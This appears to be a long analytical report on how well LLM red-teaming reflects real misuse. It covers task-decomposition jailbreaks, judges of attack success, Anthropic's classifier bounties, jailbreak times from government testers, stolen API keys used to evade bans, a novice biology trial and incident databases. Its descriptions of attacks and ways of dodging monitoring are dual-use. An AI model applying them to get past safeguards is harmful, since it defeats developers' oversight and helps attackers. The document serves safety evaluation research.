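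GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what an attacker would gain, because a refusal scores worse than a guess, which would be right about 25% of the time on these four-option questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to chance, so GPT-5's uplift, as the study defines it, is roughly 25 percentage points.

An attacker with a better open-weight model would gain less. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without that help, though its score was probably raised because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key. The key is based on agreement between models, and no biologist checked it. Answering a quiz question correctly is also very different from succeeding in the laboratory. Decomposition helped less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

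### Detecting the pieces

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a defender could recognise the pieces of a decomposed question. They measured detection by the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces. Extra training on the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

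A defender who looks at a whole account has more evidence than one who looks at a single request. The researchers took each simulated user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, and had a model judge them together. With the larger Llama-3-70B as judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. An attacker could still cause many false alarms among honest users by adding harmless questions, or avoid the check by changing accounts. The harmless requests in this test came from WMDP questions, which ordinary customers seldom ask, so the scores may not carry over to real traffic.

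Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Golchin and Wetter switched to Claude Sonnet 4 for their third set because Anthropic was already retiring Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 is several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic now offers Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better, including in longer exchanges. The studies' percentages are therefore out of date, but decomposition still works on some newer models, as Trajectory Labs found with Fable 5.1.

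### What counts as a successful attack

All these success rates depend on a judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to a classifier or language model.

To see how much this matters, the researchers attacked two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with all 520 AdvBench requests, adding an optimised string of text to each request. They gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated judges. One researcher also labelled the answers by hand and counted 48 successes. The table compares five of the judges with the hand labels.

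| Judge | What it looks for | Successes missed, of 48 | Other answers counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | An answer with none of 37 phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe text | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | A clear example of what the request asked for | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmful categories in the answer alone | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | Harm as the criteria define it | 9 | 8 |

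Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Some differences were errors, such as OpenAI Moderation flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from the cutoff for success. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top rating gave 1.3%.

The remaining differences are in what counts as success. Wan and colleagues separate instruction compliance (the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (the output could cause harm). If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, it has complied, but the joke is unlikely to fool anyone. In another case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. A judge that looks only for refusals could count both responses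 as successful attacks.

Even the human labels don't establish that an answer would help an attacker. For weapons and hacking, the labelling rule accepted steps towards the goal whether or not they would work, and for fake news it required content that could plausibly cause harm. One person also assigned all the labels and could not check every claim. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit standard rather than the truth.

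The choice of judge can't explain most of the rise that Golchin and Wetter found. When Wan and colleagues also disabled refusals inside the two models, most attacks succeeded, and the judges put the success rate anywhere from 66% to 97%. That range is much smaller than the 84-point rise on AdvBench, but it does mean that a figure such as 87.54% is less exact than two decimal places imply.

### From single questions to long sessions

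Most AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are single requests that a model can answer in one reply. Most of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, where a task can run for hours and the model's most important output may be a command it runs. A judge that reads only the final message could miss the harm. OpenAI's newer agent tests therefore score the model's actions as well as its reply.

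Scoring a long session also requires a rule for combining the results of many small requests. Suppose a task requires answers to 20 harmless-looking questions, and a model has a 95% chance of answering each one. An attacker who gives up at the first refusal has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting all 20 answers. If the attacker can reword each refused question once, with the same chance of success, the probability rises to (1 − 0.05^2)^20, or about 95%. The model's refusal rate per question is 5% in both cases. These figures assume that refusals are independent, but a model that detects signs of misuse may refuse everything that follows.

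OpenAI reports the results of its adaptive attacks for a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This suits an attacker who needs one success. When an attacker splits a task into smaller requests, the test should also record whether the collected answers complete the task, since the attacker may need many of them or only a few.

Some newer test sets cover more of this behaviour. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes two. RedCode presents coding agents with risky actions in an isolated environment, and MoCha spreads a malicious coding task over several turns. OpenAI tests conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals the user's purpose, but the whole conversation may. It began using harder cases from actual use partly because its models were already scoring near the maximum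 on older tests.

A judge of long conversations must decide when separate requests belong together. Under *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for labelling multi-turn attacks, task-splitting counts only when the user intentionally assembles the parts into something harmful. An academic explanation doesn't count as a pretext if it remains compatible with an ordinary request. These rules protect honest users, but a judge can't apply the task-splitting rule if the attacker puts each part in a new conversation.

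### Requests with an innocent reading

For many requests, it is unclear whether a model should answer or refuse. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people whether a model should respond to seven requests that an honest person or a criminal might make. When someone asked for common scam techniques to check whether their parents had been scammed, 53.7% favoured answering and 13.7% favoured refusing. For a question about how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23.2% favoured answering, 34.7% favoured refusing, and the rest were unsure. Only 12.6% favoured answering a question about how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory.

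The survey shows that a test's label for such a request is partly a matter of opinion, though a small survey can't determine what a model should do. The respondents also chose only between answering and refusing, but a model could explain how to recognise a scam without writing one. A judge that records only whether the model refused would miss the difference.

Researchers handle ambiguous requests differently. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if it would be harmful under the harmful reading of the request, even if the innocent reading is equally plausible. This rule is sensible for a worst-case test of weapons knowledge, but in computer security it would penalise a model for giving defenders the technical detail they need. *A Validated Prompt Bank* separates requests for malicious code that would run from requests for security knowledge.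 Scale's graders rate the request before they read the answer.

None of these rules resolves the case of the rental fraudsters. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot to write an advert for a two-bedroom flat, and ten of them are fraudsters who don't own one. A model that writes every advert helps the ten fraudsters, while a model that always refuses turns away 9,990 honest customers. Xu and colleagues point out that identical text can't reveal a difference in intent, so even a better judge of the prompt or the answer couldn't separate the two groups.

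OpenAI partly accounts for this by reporting needless refusals alongside unsafe answers, so a model can't improve its overall result just by refusing more. But both measures score only the model's responses, and the evidence of fraud may be elsewhere in the account's activity. A more realistic test would give the developer's monitoring staff a month of activity from simulated fraudsters and letting agents, then count how many of each the staff banned.

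## How red teams' resources compare with attackers'

A test can copy an attacker's goal and wording and still be unrealistic if the testers have more or less time, skill or access than the attacker. Red teams have more of some resources than attackers and less of others, and the balance depends on the kind of attacker.

| Resource | Red teams | Attackers | Who usually has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
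| Time | Half an hour to about two months per exercise | Hours for a curious novice, months or years for an organised group | Red teams over novices, organised groups over red teams |
| Money | Prizes of up to $35,000, or staff salaries | Little for most criminals, large payrolls for states | Red teams over most criminals, states over red teams |
| Skill | Experienced jailbreakers and subject experts | Anything from beginners to professional intruders | Red teams at jailbreaks, criminals at deceiving victims |
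| Accounts | One or a few, which the developer usually leaves open | Many, some of them stolen, which the developer tries to close | Attackers in number, red teams in security |
| Tools | Automated attackers with a large computing budget | Public agent frameworks and several companies' models | Red teams for finding jailbreaks, attackers for carrying out a whole crime |
| Access | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Public products and open-weight models | Red teams |
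| Knowledge of the safeguards | Design documents, policies and feedback | Published descriptions, and trial and error | Red teams |
| Legal freedom | Only what the law and the developer allow | Whatever they are willing to risk | Attackers |

### Effort in Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic has published detailed figures from tests of its constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains the classifiers on examples that a language model generates from written rules. Testers received a list of forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would get detailed answers to all of them.

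*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first exercise, a private bounty programme that lasted about two months. Anthropic's shorter account for the public, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds the results of a week-long open demonstration in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers later versions, including one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

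| Exercise | Participants | Estimated hours | Attempts | Payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 405 invited, 183 active | 4,720 | Not given | $95,000 in total | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | 339 | 3,700 | Over 300,000 | $55,000 in total | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
| Bounty on the Sonnet 4.5 version | Not given | 1,736 | About 198,000 | Up to $35,000 for a finding | One high-risk jailbreak, not universal |

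The hour counts are rough estimates. For the first bounty, the 90% range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may have inflated it. The figures published for Fable 5 in 2026 are of a similar size: thousands of hours and about 100,000 bounty attempts.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty, but the classifiers let some harmful information through. A method counted as universal only if it answered all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine of the 113 reports reached that level on more than six questions. More than 30 reached it on the easiest question, and four on the hardest. An attacker who needed only the easiest answer would have faced a much weaker defence than the lack of a universal jailbreak suggests.

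The classifiers in that exercise were also too strict for a commercial product, since they would have blocked about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version for Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 0.05% of that model's traffic, so it needed its own tests.

The prizes were modest for the amount of work. Payments averaged about $20 per hour worked in the first bounty and $15 in the demonstration, where only four of the 339 participants earned anything. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. A state agency that badly wanted the answers could spend far more.

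Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four participants did in the last two. Had it ended after five days, the defence would have appeared to hold completely. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may be due to the money as well as the extra time.

Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it answers more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. They found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the Sonnet 4.5 version, the lowest rate of the four versions they compared. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the version before it. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average. If findings are independent, they would produce one or none about 48% of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

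None of the 569,000 bounty attempts on the earlier version produced a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Many failed attempts by one group of testers are therefore weak evidence about what a better-equipped group could do.

### How long government experts took

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the second. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

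Developers protect some subjects much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute needed five hours to get past safeguards on biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers have since added more protection against computer attacks. According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours in spring 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

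The thousands of hours spent on Anthropic's bounties include the time of everyone who failed, so it is fairer to compare these times with the hours that successful participants reported. The one high-risk jailbreak of the Sonnet 4.5 version took 30 hours, and the only universal jailbreak of an earlier version took 100. The institute's experts were still faster, though they were attacking different systems and often knew more about the defences.

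None of these figures measures how long a novice would need. The UK AI Security Institute expects novices would need far longer, but it timed only experts. Automation could narrow the gap between the two. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals obtained a similar tool, their success would depend more on the toolmaker's skill than on their own.

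### Tests without bans or with safeguards switched off

OpenAI gave the institute's testers help that no customer gets: prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off selected safeguards and enforcement measures so that the testers could examine one part of the defence at a time.

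Switching off account bans is a sensible way to find weaknesses, since a tester who loses an account every few hours has to keep opening new ones. But it also lets testers keep trying without the risk of losing access. Suppose the model and its refusals are the same with or without bans, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts with bans off succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With bans on, suppose each attempt also has a 2% chance of closing the account. Someone with a single account then succeeds before being banned with probability 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.02), or about 5%.

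Anthropic's testers had other advantages. In the first bounty, they received a description of the system's design and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. In the demonstration, participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that an attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is slower and harder. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the defence.

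The grader could also mislead testers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in the first bounty mainly exploited the scoring. Some sent harmless versions of the questions, and others elicited very long answers that gained points through length. Many of those answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggested. Attackers have no reason to seek a high score, so they wouldn't need to spend effort on this as the testers did.

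OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that protect customers' conversations, and says the tests measure only one layer of its defences. A failure in these tests shows what might happen if the other layers also failed, but not how often that would happen.

Testing each layer separately can also miss faults in how the layers work together. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the result came from an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker would have benefited from this error, and a test of the classifier alone would not have found it.

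### How attackers get and keep access

Attackers can't ask a developer to leave their accounts open, so they look for access that is easy to replace or hard to trace. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use a customer's account at the customer's expense. Customers often expose these keys by accident in public code or mobile apps. An affiliate of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed its traffic with the rightful owners'.

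A stolen API key gives an attacker free computing and makes the activity appear under the owner's name. It doesn't by itself remove the model's refusals or the classifiers, unless the owner is a trusted customer for whom the developer has relaxed them. It probably does more to weaken monitoring and bans, since investigators may see a business with a long record of honest use. If they close the account, the honest customer loses access and the attacker moves to another key. The extortion group GTG-50020 had automated the switch, so that its system moved from its own keys to a victim's when it obtained them.

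Attackers who don't steal keys can buy access from people who do. Brokers supply resellers, who sell at a discount and replace keys as they run out. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly used another model, and its software stole the buyers' own Anthropic credentials.

Cheap access is more useful when the attack tools are also free. GTG-50020 and the hacktivist both combined stolen keys with publicly available agent frameworks. Anthropic argues that automation lowers the cost of an attack but barely changes the potential earnings, so attackers can profit from targets that once weren't worth the effort.

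| Route | Cost to the attacker | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts of one's own | Fees, phone numbers and time to replace closed accounts | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans |
| Stolen key | The effort of finding it or a broker's price; the owner pays for use | Refusals and classifiers, until the owner or developer cancels the key |
| Resold access | A discounted price and the risk of being robbed | The same safeguards, if the model is the one advertised |
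| Several companies' models | Separate fees and some extra work | Each company's safeguards, though each sees only part of the operation |
| Open-weight model | Computers to run it on | No monitoring by the developer and easily removed refusals, but usually a less capable model |

Large organisations can use several of these routes together. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had edited reports about a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of online platforms. The programme also ran AI models, mostly Chinese ones, on its own computers. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from the user's own status reports, which may make the programme look better than it was, but the company found online activity consistent with some of the tactics. No red team in Anthropic's exercises had nearly that much labour.

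Attackers who use open-weight models give up some capability, but less than they once did. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on computer-attack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A capable intruder whose account is closed can therefore switch to a model that is only months behind, provided they can afford the hardware to run it.

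Red teams' clearest advantage over attackers remains their access to unreleased models. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. OpenAI gave SecureBio GPT-6.2 Astra to test three weeks before releasing it.

Red teams can't use some of the attackers' methods themselves, but they can imitate them. For example, testers can't lawfully steal a key, but a developer could give them a consenting customer's key and let them mix their requests with the customer's own. If the monitoring staff didn't know about the exercise, the developer would learn how long such a key stays useful and could compare that with the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case.

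### A laboratory trial of novices

Many crimes require more than getting an answer from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do with the answers. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no experience of laboratory biology. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use only the internet.

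Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants worked alone and had to choose their own materials from a stocked laboratory. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

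| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial found no significant benefit from using models, as four people with them and five without completed the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with models and 12% of those without to finish. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

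Other results point to a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

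The trial is good evidence that practical skill limits what novices can do even when a model refuses no requests. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching than by reading.

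Written tests give a different impression. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. This is compatible with the finding by Hong and colleagues, who judged laboratory results rather than plans. A red team that stops at a convincing written answer measures something closer to what the institute measured.

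In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. In other ways it was harder, because they couldn't ask an experienced person for help, study between sessions or continue after eight weeks, all of which a patient group could do.

The conclusion is also limited to the models of mid-2025. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Developers have released several generations since, and people have had more practice using them. Even the upper estimate of 2.62 describes the older models, so it is not the maximum a novice could gain from Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A new trial could show whether the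 practical barrier has fallen.

### One test compared with two attackers

A single red-team result may overstate one attacker's chance of success and understate another's, as the earlier example of a tester with a 63% chance can show. Suppose a novice has one account and is a tenth as likely as the tester to succeed on each attempt, while a patient group is half as likely but has 100 accounts to use one after another. As before, each attempt by an attacker has a 2% chance of ending in a ban.

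| Who tries | Chance per attempt | Accounts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team, 1,000 attempts | 0.1% | One, with bans switched off | 63% |
| Novice | 0.01% | One | 0.5% |
| Patient group | 0.05% | 100 | 92% |

The red team's figure is more than 100 times too high for the novice, even before accounting for the practical work. If one novice in 20 could complete that work, close to the rate in the laboratory trial, the novice's overall chance would fall to about 1 in 4,000. For the group, the red team's figure is too low, even though each member is less skilled than the tester. The red team also has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and a developer reassured by that result would underestimate the group, which is the attacker most likely to succeed.

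These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the developer treats every account separately. If its investigators linked the accounts and closed all of them after the tenth ban, the group's chance of success would drop from 92% to about 22%. But the group could turn to stolen keys or an open-weight model, which the calculation leaves out. A developer could estimate the missing figures by repeating its test with bans switched on, once with a single account and once with many.

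## Whether red-team results predict incidents

A developer could accurately estimate one attacker's chance of success and still not know how many people its model will help to harm. For that, red-team results need predictive validity, which here means that they forecast the incident rate. No published study appears to have compared red-team results with later misuse across several models, so there is no direct evidence that a model with better results later has fewer incidents.

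### From attempts to incidents

The expected number of incidents involving a model over a given period is

*I* = *A* × *u* × *c* + *B*,

where *A* is the number of attempts to get past the safeguards, *u* is the share of attempts that obtain usable help, *c* is the share of those that lead to harm, and *B* is the number of incidents that need no jailbreak. A red team's attack success rate is at best an estimate of *u*. The table applies the equation to two invented models.

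| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*A*) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that obtain usable help (*u*) | 2% | 10% |
| Attempts that obtain usable help | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of those that lead to harm (*c*) | 5% | 5% |
| Incidents that follow a jailbreak | 50 | 25 |
| Incidents that need no jailbreak (*B*) | 400 | 40 |
| All incidents | 450 | 65 |

Model X has a fifth of Model Y's attack success rate but twice as many incidents from jailbreaks, because attackers make ten times as many attempts on it. X is still safer per attempt. A developer choosing safeguards would care about the success rate, while a police force planning its workload would care about the total number of incidents.

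Most of X's incidents resemble the rental fraud, which requires no jailbreak. If X's developer halved the success rate to 1%, it would therefore prevent only 25 of the 450 incidents, or less than 6%. A red team could correctly report a large improvement even though the total number of incidents hardly changed.

The terms also affect one another. Attackers probably make more attempts on a model they expect to comply, so a high *u* can raise *A*. If better safeguards lead them to switch to a competitor's model, incidents shift from one developer to the other.

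Red teams rarely measure *c*. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without showing whether users could act on it. Red teams also rarely compare the result with what people could do using a web search, so they can't show how many incidents would have happened anyway.

### What a clean result rules out

When a red team finds nothing, the statistical rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a success, the upper limit is therefore about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 50,000 attempts would produce about 150 successes.

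In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this kind of calculation to defend prompt sets as well as criticise them. If a model gives harmful help on 1% of requests, a set of 520 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of missing the problem. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance rises to 59%. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

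The tests must also be independent, and prompts that share a template usually aren't independent of each other. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, they are equivalent to about 526 independent prompts by a standard correction that Kaur describes. This raises the upper limit from 0.3% to roughly 0.6%.

Dependence between attempts is a bigger problem when people adapt their attacks. In Kaur's terms, a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. In Anthropic's first bounty on its constitutional classifiers, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed. Counting every message as a trial would give a much lower limit, but with little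 justification.

Skilled testers can make a clean result more informative. Suppose a team would break 90% of models with a serious weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a weak one. In Kaur's example, which compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a prompt set would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence. But somebody has to measure the team's two success rates, for example by giving it a reference model with a known weakness. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

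All these limits apply only to requests like those in the test. If attackers use a kind of request the test leaves out, a million clean answers place no limit on their success rate. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests from ordinary chatbot users and found that the test prompts were much more similar to one another than to the users' requests. This doesn't show that the prompts differ from attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

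### When success rates are comparable

Comparing two models' attack success rates can help predict which model will have fewer incidents only if the rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is valid only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure them accurately (measurement validity).

One earlier study failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one on the same model. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one response with the older method. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful about 98% of the time, so this comparison can't establish whether the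 new method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each unmodified request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an old open-weight model, using a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

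Measurement can fail because of the prompts or the judge. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Judges differ in how they define success, and even one judge can make different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the average measured rate is

measured rate = *t* × α + *f* × (1 − α),

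where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

False alarms matter most for well-protected models. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would report a success rate of about 2.9%. A small difference in false alarms could easily make two models swap places in a ranking. In a small test, chance can also change the order. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 0.5%.

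Even a valid comparison of red-team results may not predict incidents. Two developers could use the same prompts, judge and number of attempts, and accurately measure which model better resists those prompts, even if no criminal sends such requests.

### The closest studies of prediction

OpenAI has run the closest available test of whether safety results predict behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They counted undesirable replies of 20 kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or lies about using a tool. After the new model's release, they applied the same measures to its actual conversations.

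They compared these forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the rate of bad replies changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts predicted it in 7.

Seven out of 13 is about what a coin toss would achieve, but with so few cases, the challenging prompts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. OpenAI chose those prompts because they were difficult, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but less suitable for estimating how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

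OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from replayed conversations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that the new model would behave like the old one worked about as well overall. Replaying conversations gave the closer forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and helped mainly when rates changed substantially. Anyone who claims that red teaming predicts misuse should therefore have to show that it does so better than the previous model's rates do.

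The study measures bad replies rather than harm to victims, so it only partly tests whether red-team results predict incidents. Williams and colleagues also excluded many places where attackers work, including the API, the coding agent Codex, business accounts and temporary chats, as well as users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. A careful criminal would probably opt out of training. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red teaming for rare, severe risks.

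In computer security, Shank and Nahorney (2026) compared red-team exercises with real attacks in *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, using incidents recorded by their employer, the security company Expel. Only 2.5% of all incidents were on cloud systems, and red teams caused 32.2% of those. In the cloud, the testers tried to move from one system to another, which none of the recorded attackers did. On individual computers, attackers stole data and set up ways to keep their access, but no recorded exercise tested either.

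Some of these differences come from rules that forbid testers to remove a client's data. Shank and Nahorney also blame incentives, because clients tend to value a team more if it gets in. Their data include only activity that Expel noticed, and they didn't check whether clients with bad test results suffered more break-ins later. But the mismatch exists even though cybersecurity has established methods for emulating attackers, so AI developers can't assume that their own tests concentrate on the most likely misuse.

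### What incident databases count

Testing whether red-team results predict incidents would also require reliable incident counts. Two public databases are the obvious candidates. The OECD's monitor automatically collects news about AI and sorts it with language models. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports and human editors to check them.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD monitor with the AI Incident Database. At the time of the comparison, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count combines how often people report harm, how much they use AI,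 and how often use leads to harm. Only the last of these could show whether a model had become safer.

An incident enters either database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI, keeps a record and tells a person who reports it, and the database then finds the report and accepts it. If half of the incidents that reached each of these six steps passed it, the database would count fewer than 2% of all incidents. A tenant who loses a deposit may tell the police but has no way to know that a chatbot wrote the advert, so the rental fraud would usually fail at the second step.

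Recorded incidents vary enormously in size. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* is a single incident, but it is based on a Google report about many attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026. The OECD monitor can also count one event more than once, because it groups articles within a four-day window and later coverage may become a new incident.

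Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries described large numbers of people, so their estimate of cases rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three of the 12 entries described safety tests that had produced harmful answers. A researcher who checked red-team results against entries like these would partly be comparing them with other tests.

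Incident counts can depend as much on the choice of database as on the harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The gap partly depends on which copy the researchers kept when an incident appeared in more than one database. They found that harm to children occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside a defect in the model. They treat this result as provisional because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about the causes. If it is right, tests of a model alone miss much of what determines the incident rate.

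Comparisons between developers have further problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and company disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It normally links an incident to the companies that provided and deployed the finished system, not to the supplier of the underlying model. A fraud committed through a dating app that runs on Claude could therefore count against the app's owner and not Anthropic.

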